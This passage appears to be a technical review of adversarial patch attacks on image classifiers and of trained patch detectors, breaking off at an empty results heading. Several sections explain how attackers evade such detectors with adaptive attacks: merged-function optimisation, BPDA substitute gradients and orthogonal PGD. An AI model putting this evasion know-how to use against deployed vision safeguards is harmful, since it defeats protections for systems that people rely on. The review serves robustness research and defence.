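# Removing adversarial patches with a trained detector before classification, and how such detectors fail on attacks they were not trained on

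## Adversarial patches and the idea of removing them first

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses freely to change a model's output. It can be a block of pixels pasted into an image file or a printed sticker placed in front of a camera. One defense is to remove the patch before the model runs. A separate network, the patch detector, marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, a fixed rule paints over them, and the cleaned image goes to the original, unmodified model. The defender trains the detector on images containing patches from known attack methods. The main doubt is whether the detector will also find patches that were not in its training data.

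The cleaned image goes to the downstream model, which is either an image classifier that gives the whole image one label or an object detector that finds and labels each object in it. The removal step is the same for both, but a result for one may not hold for the other.

### What a classifier computes and how a patch changes it

A colour image reaches a classifier as an array of numbers, three per pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier turns the array into a list of probabilities, one per class. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write f(x)ᵢ for the probability that image x belongs to class i. The classifier's answer c(x) is the class with the highest probability:

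c(x) = arg maxᵢ f(x)ᵢ

During training, a loss function ℓ measures how far these probabilities are from the correct label. The training procedure computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how changing each weight in the network would raise or lower the loss. An attacker with access to the network can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the image's pixels, and change the pixels in whatever direction makes the answer wrong.

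Most early attacks of this kind spread tiny changes over the whole picture. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the change be small and confined it to one place. In their demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

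They wanted one patch that would work in any scene, so they optimised it over many scenes at once:

p̂ = arg maxₚ E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here p is the patch, ŷ is the class the attacker wants, and A rotates or rescales the patch by t and pastes it into image x at location l. E averages over random training images, locations and transformations. The optimisation pastes the current patch into a random picture at a random place and angle, computes the probability of "toaster", adjusts the patch's pixels to raise it, and repeats with another picture. Because of the averaging, the finished patch does not depend on a particular background or camera angle.

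Brown and colleagues trained some patches on five classifiers jointly, and others on four before testing them on a fifth. Both kinds worked far better than a plain photograph of a toaster pasted into the image. They believe that a network trained to give one label per picture learns to pick out the most salient item, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. A printed patch also had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

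Patches transfer much better to some networks than to others. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) supplies patches for testing classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested ten classifiers on ten of these patches, which had been optimised against three older networks. The mean accuracy of VGG-16 fell from 78.30% to 46.45%, while that of ViT-B/16, which uses the newer transformer design, fell only from 85.10% to 82.68%. Beyond classification, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists physical attacks on traffic-sign, person and vehicle detection, some of which the attacker wears as clothing.

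A patch that must work everywhere is harder to make than a patch for one known picture. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, use patches fitted to a single image and a single location, and call this attack strictly stronger than the universal kind. The usual way to make such a patch is masked projected gradient descent, or masked PGD. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *PatchZero*, give its update rule, which in slightly simplified notation is:

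xₖ₊₁[patch] = C{ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(xₖ, y)) }[patch]

Starting from image xₖ with true label y, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value and keeps only its sign. Each value then moves by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in the method's name. The function C clips values to the permitted range, and the suffix [patch] means that only pixels inside the chosen rectangle change. With a positive gradient and a step of 0.01, a pixel value of 0.50 becomes 0.51, whatever the gradient's size. Xu and colleagues ran 100 steps of 0.01 against their ImageNet classifier, which is just enough to change a pixel from black to white. When the permitted range is the whole interval from 0 to 1, as in the main experiments of Liu and colleagues, the attacker can choose any pixel values inside the patch, much as someone printing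 a patch could.

### Find, mask and fill

*IPG* (2025), a paper on generating patches for training, sorts defences into certified defence, robust training, and detection and removal. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits, typically on size and number, can defeat it. Robust training trains the downstream model on attacked images with their correct labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that such training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean data.

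Detecting and removing patches first is meant to avoid both problems. The classifier needs no retraining, so its owner can put the patch detector in front of a network that already works. If the detector marks nothing on a clean image, the classifier receives the image unchanged, and clean accuracy stays the same. The approach relies on an observation by Xu and colleagues that patches tend to be highly textured and look unlike natural images, so a network should be able to learn the difference. Training data is also easy to produce, because a defender who pastes a patch into a picture already knows which pixels it covers.

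The defence consists of three operations. The patch detector d assigns each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch. A threshold, commonly 0.5, turns the probabilities into a patch mask M, which is 1 where the probability exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. A constant c then replaces the masked pixels:

x′ = x ⊙ (1 − M) + c · M,  with M = 1 where d(x) > 0.5 and 0 elsewhere

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The downstream model receives only x′. Xu and colleagues use an equivalent convention in which the mask has zeros on the patch. They fill the patch with the dataset's average pixel value, while Liu and colleagues fill it with black (zeros). The choice seems to matter little. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven defences for object detectors and found that simple erasure such as black filling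 generally works.

Suppose a greyscale image of 5 by 5 pixels shows a bright vertical bar (0.8) on a dark background (0.2), and an attacker has put a 2 by 2 patch in the top right corner. The fill value is 0.4.

```
image with patch           patch probability             cleaned image
0.2  0.2  0.8  1.0  0.0    0.01  0.02  0.10  0.97  0.94    0.2  0.2  0.8  0.4  0.4
0.2  0.2  0.8  0.0  1.0    0.01  0.03  0.20  0.91  0.62    0.2  0.2  0.8  0.4  0.4
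0.2  0.2  0.8  0.2  0.2    0.01  0.02  0.05  0.12  0.08    0.2  0.2  0.8  0.2  0.2
0.2  0.2  0.8  0.2  0.2    0.01  0.01  0.03  0.02  0.02    0.2  0.2  0.8  0.2  0.2
0.2  0.2  0.8  0.2  0.2    0.01  0.01  0.02  0.01  0.01    0.2  0.2  0.8  0.2  0.2
```

Four pixels have probabilities above 0.5, so they are set to 0.4. This does not restore the background under the patch, which was 0.2, but it removes the attacker's values and leaves the bar intact, so a classifier that recognises vertical bars should still give the right answer.

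Small changes to the example could make the defence fail. If the detector had missed the patch, the mask would be empty and the attack would go through. If the probability at the weakest patch pixel had been 0.45 instead of 0.62, the mask would have covered three pixels and left the fourth at the value the attacker chose. Widening the mask by a pixel on every side could guard against such leaks, but here it would erase three of the bar's five pixels. And if the attacker had placed the patch over the bar, even a perfect mask would have erased part of the bar. Xu and colleagues show real failures of all three kinds: a patch that blends into its background and goes undetected, adversarial pixels that leak past the mask, and a patch that sits on top of the main object.

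When the mask is right, the rest of the pipeline works well, so the defense against small patches depends almost entirely on finding them. Xu and colleagues tested this on classifiers by replacing the patch detector's output with the true mask. On ImageNet, Masked PGD patches covering 2% of the image cut accuracy from 81.62% to 14.35%, and painting over the true patch area restored it to 81.42%. On remote-sensing images, with patches covering 9% of the picture, the true mask restored accuracy to 87.8%, compared with 92.9% on clean images. The remaining gap of five points is presumably due to hiding part of the scene.

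Finding a patch here means locating it, not just detecting that an image contains one. The detectors that Kumar and Agarwal study take a whole image and output only "clean" or "patched". Liu and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare their system with DetectorGuard, an earlier defence that issues an alert under attack without locating the patch. An alarm can be useful where a person can step in or the system can safely refuse to answer, but a car that has raised an alarm about a road sign still has no label for the sign. Any patch mask can also serve as an alarm, since marked pixels indicate a suspected patch, but an alarm doesn't provide a mask. A network can correctly output "patched" after detecting one conspicuous corner, without locating the rest of the patch so that it can be covered.

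### Four ways a patch can be unseen

Papers in this field often report that a defence generalises to "unseen" attacks. The word covers situations of very different difficulty.

The mildest case is a new pattern from a known method. An attacker reruns the same optimisation for a different target class, which changes the pixels but keeps the general look. Kumar and Agarwal test this by training on 60% of 2,000 clean images and 2,000 images carrying one particular patch. Their "seen" test uses the remaining 40% with the same patch, so the photographs are new and only the patch repeats. Their "unseen" test replaces that patch with others from the same set of ten. Liu and colleagues test a related case, new shapes and sizes, by training on squares and attacking with circles, triangles and other outlines.

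Detectors can also be tested on attack methods they were not trained on. Liu and colleagues generate their attack examples with PGD and then test on DPatch, an attack designed for object detectors, and on MIM, which adds momentum to the gradient steps. Xu and colleagues train on one of three attack methods and test on all three. These tests are fair, but the methods are similar because they all follow gradients through the downstream model and none constrains how the patch looks. Success on these tests is therefore weaker evidence than the phrase "unseen attack method" suggests.

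A new visual style is harder for a patch detector to handle, because it can remove the cue the detector learned. A naturalistic patch must look like an ordinary picture, such as a dog or a cartoon, and attackers often produce it with a generative model (a network that makes images) instead of adjusting pixels one by one. If the detector has in effect learned to find noisy texture, it may miss a well-made picture of a dog, which has little of that texture. Brown and colleagues, who introduced the adversarial patch, also tested disguised ones. They forced some patches to stay close to a chosen starting image, and found that one disguised as a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign kept much of its effectiveness.

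Finally, the attacker can optimise the patch to escape the patch detector's mask as well as fool the downstream model, possibly using a method and style the detector was trained on. A new pattern or style may fall outside the training examples by chance, but this attacker deliberately searches for whatever those examples failed to cover, and can keep searching until a patch evades the detector.

A single experiment often changes several of these things at once, which makes it difficult to tell which one caused a failure. For instance, Zheng and colleagues kept two attacks on person detection out of their training data, and each uses a new method as well as new patterns. The attacker's goal can also change. Most patches against object detectors hide an object, usually a person, but some make the model report an object that isn't there.

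### Attacks that take the patch detector into account

An attacker's options depend on how much they know about the system. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, which researchers make to test a system against the worst case.

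For removal defences, it also matters which part of the system the attacker uses that knowledge on. Xu and colleagues distinguish a downstream-only attack, which uses gradients from the downstream model and ignores the patch detector, from an adaptive attack, which uses gradients from both. The downstream-only attack is plausible because Brown and colleagues expected people to share patches online for others to print, and someone who prints one may not know that a patch detector exists. However, testing against this attack gives little evidence of how well a defence resists an attacker who does know. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested under weak assumptions and later broken by stronger attacks, and it calls for tests with strong adaptive attacks.

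An adaptive attack runs into a technical obstacle at the threshold. For a single patch pixel with value xᵢ, the fill formula gives

∂x′ᵢ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Mᵢ) + (c − xᵢ) · ∂Mᵢ/∂xᵢ

The mask value Mᵢ jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is zero (or undefined exactly at the jump) and the second term disappears. If the mask covers the pixel, Mᵢ is 1 and the first term disappears too. The exact gradient is therefore zero for every pixel of a fully covered patch, and masked PGD leaves the patch unchanged. This failure does not show that the system is robust, because a patch that defeats it may well exist.

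Athalye and colleagues got past such obstacles with a technique they named backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the system forward unchanged, including the hard threshold, but replaces the threshold with a similar smooth function when computing gradients. The loss is therefore still that of the real system. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in the forward pass too, the attack became much less effective or failed completely. The gradients from BPDA are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but they are accurate enough to guide it. Of nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, seven depended on broken gradients of some kind. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other in part.

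Researchers use two substitutes for the threshold in a patch detector. Xu and colleagues use the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With a sigmoid centred on 0.5 and a steepness of 10, the weakest patch pixel in the example above, at probability 0.62, gets a slope of about 1.8, while the most confident one, at 0.97, gets about 0.09. The attack therefore concentrates on pixels that are already close to dropping out of the mask. Liu and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, which treats the threshold as if it returned its input unchanged, giving every pixel a slope of 1. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and calls the estimator clearly biased, but notes that it has the right sign for a single layer.

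Researchers have not settled which substitute makes the stronger attack. Xu and colleagues believe that the straight-through version is weaker than their sigmoid, but they could not compare the two systems directly because the other system's code was not yet public. Liu and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks on their own defence, and the straight-through version was the strongest. The 2013 paper, which was about training networks rather than attacking them, reported better results without the sigmoid's slope.

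This uncertainty applies to every robustness figure for such a defence, because an adaptive attack with a poor substitute gradient can fail even against a weak system. One of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues list is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack on the same defence. The white-box attacker knows strictly more, so the most likely explanation is that the gradients are misleading.

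## Earlier detectors of adversarial images and how they were evaded

Patch detectors follow earlier work on attacks that make tiny changes throughout an image. Because these changes are not confined to one region, a detector for such attacks classifies the whole image as natural or adversarial.

### A small network trained on attack examples

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small convolutional network to a classifier as a detector. The detector takes the features computed at one of the classifier's inner layers and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. They first trained the classifier on ordinary images. Then they made one adversarial version of every training image, froze the classifier's weights, and trained the detector to distinguish these from the originals.

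They used three families of attack, all of which make changes that people cannot see. The fast method takes one step along the sign of the loss gradient. The iterative method takes ten smaller steps and keeps the total change within a limit ε. DeepFool repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest boundary between two classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30%, and above 90% for those that reduced it to below 10%. Half the test images were natural and half were adversarial, so guessing would score 50%.

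Metzen and colleagues then tested each detector on attacks it had not been trained on. The table gives detector accuracy in percent on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The size of an attack's change is measured as either the largest change to any pixel value ("Max") or the straight-line distance ("Euclidean").

| Trained on | Fast | Iterative (max) | Iterative (Euclidean) | DeepFool (Euclidean) | DeepFool (max) |
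|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 89 | 84 | 66 | 61 | 80 |
| Iterative (max) | 88 | 87 | 74 | 66 | 83 |
| Iterative (Euclidean) | 63 | 61 | 90 | 78 | 69 |
| DeepFool (Euclidean) | 84 | 81 | 88 | 85 | 83 |
| DeepFool (max) | 89 | 89 | 87 | 81 | 91 |

The two iterative attacks differ only in how they measure and limit the change, yet a detector trained on the Euclidean one scored 61% on the other, not far above guessing. Detectors trained on DeepFool did well against every attack on this dataset but transferred poorly on CIFAR-10, so results on one dataset don't show which attack is best to train on for another. Metzen and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on whether different attacks choose consistently among the many possible changes.

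Detectors trained on small changes also recognised larger ones from the same attack, but those trained on large changes were worse at recognising small ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports the same asymmetry for a similar detector. One exception was a detector trained on the weakest Euclidean attack on ImageNet, which never did better than chance, while one trained on a version with three times the limit detected that same weak attack with 78% accuracy. The weak examples evidently contained a detectable pattern that the detector trained on them had not learned.

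All of these attacks ignored the detector. Metzen and colleagues also built one that did not, by having the attacker maximise a weighted sum of two losses:

(1 − σ) · J_cls(x, y) + σ · J_det(x, adversarial)

The first term is the classifier's loss on the true label y, and the second is the detector's loss on the verdict "adversarial". Raising the sum pushes the classifier towards a wrong label and the detector towards the verdict "not adversarial". With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, detector accuracy fell close to chance and the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of images correctly, even though no pixel value changed by more than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

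They responded by generating fresh attacks against the current detector throughout training, drawing σ at random each time. The detector's accuracy then stayed above 70% for every σ they tried. They measured this with the same attack method that supplied the training examples, so it gives little idea of how the detector would do against a better one. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes a later version of this training as a minimax game, in which the attacker changes the image to raise the loss and the defender changes the detector's weights to lower it.

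### Ten detectors under a stronger attack

Within months, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) used a better attack to test ten detectors from seven papers. Three, including the one from Metzen and colleagues, used a second neural network. Three relied on principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along each. Two compared statistics of natural and adversarial images, and the last two checked whether blurring the image or randomly changing the network altered the classifier's answer.

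Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against up to three kinds of attacker: one who did not know the detector existed, one who was fully informed, and one who knew only how the defender had trained it.

Even attackers who did not know a detector was present did well by using a stronger optimiser than the detectors' developers had used. The detector of Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images. If one image in a hundred were adversarial, a thousand images would produce about 8 correct alarms and 277 false ones. Six of the ten detectors were significantly weaker than their developers had believed, even against attacks not designed to evade them.

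For the attacker with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner merged classifier and detector into one function. Let Z_F(x)ᵢ be the classifier's raw score for class i out of N, and let Z_D(x) be the detector's raw score, positive for "adversarial". The merged function G keeps the N class scores and adds one more:

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

When the top class score is 10, a detector score of 0.3 gives the extra class a score of 13, so G outputs the extra class, while a detector score of −0.2 gives it only 8, so G outputs the ordinary class. An image that G assigns to the attacker's chosen class has therefore fooled both networks, and the attacker can run a standard attack on G as if it were a single classifier.

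This completely defeated the detector of Metzen and colleagues. The average distance between the original and altered images rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the changes remained invisible. The attacker with partial knowledge trained a substitute detector on separate data and attacked that instead. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 84% of the resulting images also fooled the real detector, and 98% did when the attacker allowed somewhat larger changes.

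Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against an attacker with full knowledge, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Detectors built from a second neural network were the least effective. Carlini and Wagner find this unsurprising, since an attack that can fool one network can presumably fool two.

Another case relevant to patch detectors is one of the component-based methods, which separated natural from adversarial MNIST digits well. Carlini and Wagner found that it relied on the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST images and which the attacks had made slightly positive. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference between natural and adversarial images vanished. Even on MNIST, an attacker could have removed the difference by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

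A detector can look robust because the attack used to test it was poorly designed. The most resistant of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested switched off random parts of the classifier and measured how much its outputs varied. It still caught 60% of the altered images in their first attack with full knowledge of the detector. They traced the attack's failure to a loss function that gradient descent handles badly, and after they replaced it, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

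Based on these results, they advise anyone proposing a new defence to use the strongest known attacks and show that an attacker who knows the defence still fails. True and false positive rates should be reported together, ideally as the true positive rate at 1% false positives, because a single accuracy figure does not show the trade-off between them. They also recommend testing on more than MNIST and publishing the code. Athalye and colleagues later added that the adaptive attack must come after the defence is final, and that any change to the defence requires a new attack. They also recommend running several attacks and counting the most damaging one for each image.

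Following this advice turned out to be hard. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, identified one reason that detectors can look stronger than they are. An attack on a weighted sum of losses often uses up its permitted change fooling the detector by a wide margin while the classifier still answers correctly, or fooling the classifier by a wide margin while the detector still flags the image. Their attack targets whichever network is not yet fooled and removes the part of each step that would undo progress on the other. It cut classifier accuracy to 0% on four detectors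 that no one had broken before.

Some recent work tests the classifier and detector together. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), for example, runs gradient attacks through both, with substitute gradients where a component would block the real ones. Even so, *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that a detector can do well against fixed attacks and fail once the attacker includes the detector's score in the attack objective.

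### Why detection is about as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) presents a theorem suggesting that the repeated failures were not due to bad luck or poor engineering. The theorem applies to a detector and a classifier combined into one system that either outputs a label or rejects the image.

The theorem needs a metric d, a measure of distance between images that obeys the triangle inequality: going from one image to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. The system counts as robust on a natural image x, up to distance ε, if two conditions hold:

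1. It gives x itself the correct label. (Without this condition, a system that rejected everything would pass.)
2. For every image within distance ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects.

Tramèr proves that if a system meets both conditions on all but a share β of natural images, one can build from it a classifier that never rejects an image. For all but at most a share β of natural images x, this classifier gives the right label to every image within ε/2 of x. Its error on clean images is no higher than the original system's.

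Given a possibly altered image x̂, the new classifier first runs the original system. If the system outputs a label, the classifier outputs that label too. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and outputs that image's label. If there is none, it guesses.

To see why this is right, take a natural image x on which the original system is robust, and let x̂ lie within ε/2 of it. If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct by condition 2. If it rejects x̂, the search cannot come back empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x by condition 1. The search may find some other image x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

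d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within ε of x. The system accepted x′, and by condition 2 it can only have done so with the correct label. The argument resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The classifier is impractical because finding an accepted image among all those nearby is an intractable optimisation problem for a neural network. It needs no more training data than the original system, though, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. If so, even an impractical classifier far better than the best known would be surprising. This is the weakest step in the argument, and Tramèr presents it as a judgment from current evidence. Conversely, a second theorem turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into an inefficient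 detector robust at ε, but the detector's clean accuracy drops to the classifier's robust accuracy.

Tramèr used the first theorem to check 14 published detectors. One of them claimed 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of Euclidean length up to 2.9. By the theorem, that implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. For 12 of the 14, the claims implied a classifier far beyond the state of the art, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. The theorem doesn't show that the claims are false, but most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke several of them. Certified defences fit the theorem closely, with robust accuracy of 39% for a classifier at a distance of 4/255 and 37% for a detector at twice that distance.

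The theorem does not carry over directly to patches. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and Tramèr points out that this measure is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. In a 5 by 5 image, a 2 by 2 patch in one corner changes four pixels, and a second one in the opposite corner changes another four. A single square patch that makes both changes must cover all 25 pixels, whereas the triangle inequality would allow at most eight. The step from ε/2 + ε/2 to ε therefore fails. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for patches.

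A defence that removes patches also differs from these detectors because it labels every image instead of rejecting some. By Tramèr's definitions it is already a classifier, so its robust accuracy can be compared directly with that of other robust classifiers, without needing a theorem to relate them.

### The first patch removers

Despite this record, defenders had some reason for optimism about patches, because a patch concentrates its effect in one place and leaves a much larger signal than an invisible change spread over the whole image. In 2018, two groups tried to exploit this with defenses that used fixed rules and were not trained on attack examples.

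Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, treated the patch like a watermark stamped on a photograph. The method, called digital watermarking, computes a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the classifier's answer. The influential pixels are scattered in a natural image but cluster tightly on the patch in an attacked one. The method selects pixels whose saliency exceeds a fixed threshold, cleans up the resulting regions, discards those below a fixed area, and blacks out the rest in the image.

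Hayes tested the defence with the classifier VGG-19 on 400 ImageNet images, mostly against LaVAN, an attack that fits a small patch to one image and one location. When LaVAN aimed for a particular wrong class with 90% confidence, the defence undid 98% of successful attacks with patches covering 2% of the image, but only 15.3% with patches covering a quarter of it. When LaVAN stopped as soon as the classifier gave any wrong label, the defence undid 63% of successful attacks with 2% patches, because these weaker patches dominate the saliency map less.

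Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 74.2% to 65.4%. When there is no patch, the most influential region is usually the object itself, and the method blacks out part of it. Using the full ImageNet validation set and a different classifier, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, measured higher accuracy with the digital watermarking defense on images with a small LaVAN patch (67.70%) than on clean images (52.77%).

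Naseer and colleagues used a cue from the picture alone. Neighbouring pixels inside a patch tend to differ sharply, so they computed the size of the local change at each pixel and rescaled it to between 0 and 1, calling the result g(x). They divided the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, set g to zero in every block whose average was 0.1 or less, and darkened what remained:

x′ = x ⊙ (1 − λ · g(x))

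The product λ · g(x) cannot exceed 1. With λ at 2.3, the strongest setting, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 75.61% to 71.05%. With LaVAN patches covering 2% of the image, accuracy was 70.90%, compared with 11.00% without the defence.

Both papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence. Hayes argued that attacking the defended model directly would fail, because the mask covers the patch as soon as it becomes influential, leaving the attacker with the zero gradient described earlier. Hayes did evade the defence by scattering the altered pixels. With 2% of pixels changed anywhere in the image, the defence undid only 4.6% of attacks, though such an attack is no longer a patch. Naseer and colleagues attacked their own method with BPDA, the substitute-gradient technique, and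 reported that it succeeded on 18% of images, compared with 88% for the undefended classifier.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, evaded both digital watermarking and local gradient smoothing with square patches placed only in the corners of the image. Against digital watermarking they used BPDA, computing gradients as if the defence left the image unchanged. Against local gradient smoothing they computed gradients through the darkening formula, which gave enough information even though the block selection has no useful gradient. On ImageNet, with patches of 42 by 42 pixels (about 2% of the image), accuracy under digital watermarking fell from 56% to 13% once the attack took the defence into account. Under local gradient smoothing, accuracy fell from 78% to 14%, and with patches of 60 by 60 pixels it fell from 71% to 3%.

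The very large gap between the 14% accuracy here and the 18% attack success that Naseer and colleagues had reported may come partly from the attacks' goals, since Naseer and colleagues aimed for one particular wrong label and Chiang and colleagues accepted any. The choice of gradient probably matters more. Standard BPDA assumes that the defence barely changes the image, which is a poor assumption for a formula that turns much of the patch black.

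Chiang and colleagues responded with the first certified defence against patches, which tracks the range of values each layer could take under any patch and checks that the correct class always scores highest. Their best model for 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10 had only 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy, and they thought the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet. *PatchCleanser* (2021) says the failure of the two rule-based removers inspired many further certified defences. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) raised clean accuracy to 86% and certified accuracy to 60% in the same CIFAR-10 setting.

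Another response was to train a patch detector. A trained network doesn't depend on one hand-picked cue with a hand-set threshold, and unlike digital watermarking, it can learn from clean images to leave them unchanged. Its designers can also train it on patches built to evade it, as Metzen and colleagues had done with a detector for changes spread over the whole image.

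## PatchZero: a patch detector in front of an image classifier

PatchZero, Xu and colleagues' system, applies the find, mask and fill procedure to image classification and adds little to it. They tested it against attackers who ignored the detector and attackers who took it into account. They also measured how well the system would do with a perfect mask, to separate detection failures from the damage caused by masking itself.

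### The network and its training images

The patch detector is PSPNet, a standard network for semantic segmentation, which means assigning every pixel in a picture to a category such as road or sky. Here the only categories are patch and not patch. PSPNet computes image features with a ResNet-50, a common image network, and averages them over regions of several sizes, from the whole picture down to small grid cells. It labels each pixel using these averages and the features at that pixel's position. Xu, Xiao and colleagues give this mix of scales as one reason for choosing PSPNet, since patches come in different sizes, in *Task-agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022), an earlier version of the PatchZero paper.

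PatchZero trains its detector on photographs, half of them clean and half with a patch of random size at a random place. Without the clean half, the detector might learn that every picture contains a patch and erase part of an ordinary photograph. On a clean image the correct mask is empty, so marking any pixel raises the loss.

The main part of the loss is the cross-entropy, to which PSPNet adds two auxiliary terms. For a pixel i to which the detector assigns the patch probability d(x)ᵢ, the cross-entropy is

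−log d(x)ᵢ if the pixel belongs to the patch, and −log(1 − d(x)ᵢ) if it does not

In the example with the vertical bar, the patch pixel with probability 0.97 adds 0.03 to the loss, while the one with probability 0.62 adds 0.48. Training therefore mainly improves the detector's predictions on pixels where it is unsure or wrong.

Accuracy per pixel is a poor measure of a patch detector because patch pixels are rare. If a patch covers 2% of an image and only half the images have one, 99% of the pixels are clean, so a detector that never marked anything would be 99% accurate. Recall, the share of patch pixels that the detector marks, and precision, the share of marked pixels that belong to a patch, are more useful.

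At test time the threshold is 0.5. Xu and colleagues noticed that the detector sometimes missed pixels along the border of a patch, so they enlarged the mask by a few pixels. For a patch of 77 by 77 pixels in a 256 by 256 image, two extra pixels on every side hide another 632 pixels, only about 1% of the image. PatchZero fills the masked area with the dataset's mean. Normalisation, a routine step, subtracts this mean from every image, so the filled pixels become zero, which gives the system its name.

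### Why training has two stages

Xu and colleagues first train the detector on patches from downstream-only attacks. These patches depend only on the classifier, whose weights never change, so they remain effective as the detector changes. Once the detector begins to converge, a second stage trains it on patches from adaptive attacks, which use the sigmoid substitute described earlier to get gradients through the threshold. Adaptive patches become outdated when the detector's weights change, so the second stage makes new ones at every training step.

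It would seem simpler to start with adaptive attacks. Xu and colleagues argue against this because an untrained detector produces random gradients, which mislead the attack. The chain rule shows where those gradients come in. Applied to the fill formula, it gives this gradient for a pixel j inside the patch:

∂ℓ/∂xⱼ = (1 − Mⱼ) · ∂ℓ/∂x′ⱼ + Σᵢ ∂ℓ/∂x′ᵢ · (c − xᵢ) · s′(d(x)ᵢ) · ∂d(x)ᵢ/∂xⱼ

Here s′ is the slope of the sigmoid. The term before the plus sign is the pixel's direct effect on the classifier, which exists only while the mask leaves the pixel uncovered. The sum is its indirect effect, because changing pixel j alters the detector's output at many pixels i and therefore what the mask covers. Every term in the sum contains ∂d(x)ᵢ/∂xⱼ, and in an untrained detector those values are determined by the random starting weights.

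Suppose the direct effect for some pixel is +0.2 and the sum is −0.5. Masked PGD uses only the sign of the sum, so it darkens the pixel by a full step, although the classifier's gradient alone would have brightened it. After many such steps, the patch reflects the detector's random weights more than any weakness of the classifier. It is a poor example of an adversarial patch, and training the detector to find it helps little. A detector that can already find ordinary patches gives the attack useful gradients, which lead to patches that are harder to find.

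Xu and colleagues also say that training in two stages is much faster, though they give no training times. The speedup is plausible, because an adaptive attack must run both networks forwards and backwards at every step, and the second stage repeats the attack for every batch of images.

Xu and colleagues found that the second stage settled after some number of rounds, when the attack stopped producing more damaging patches. This was not obvious in advance, since the attacker can always respond to the latest detector. Over the rounds, the patches became visibly more colourful and granular than those from downstream-only attacks. But the training was shown to settle against only one kind of attack. The tests of the finished system use the same optimisers and the same sigmoid as the training, so a different adaptive attack might still do better. The same doubt applied to the retrained detector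 of Metzen and colleagues.

### Results on ImageNet

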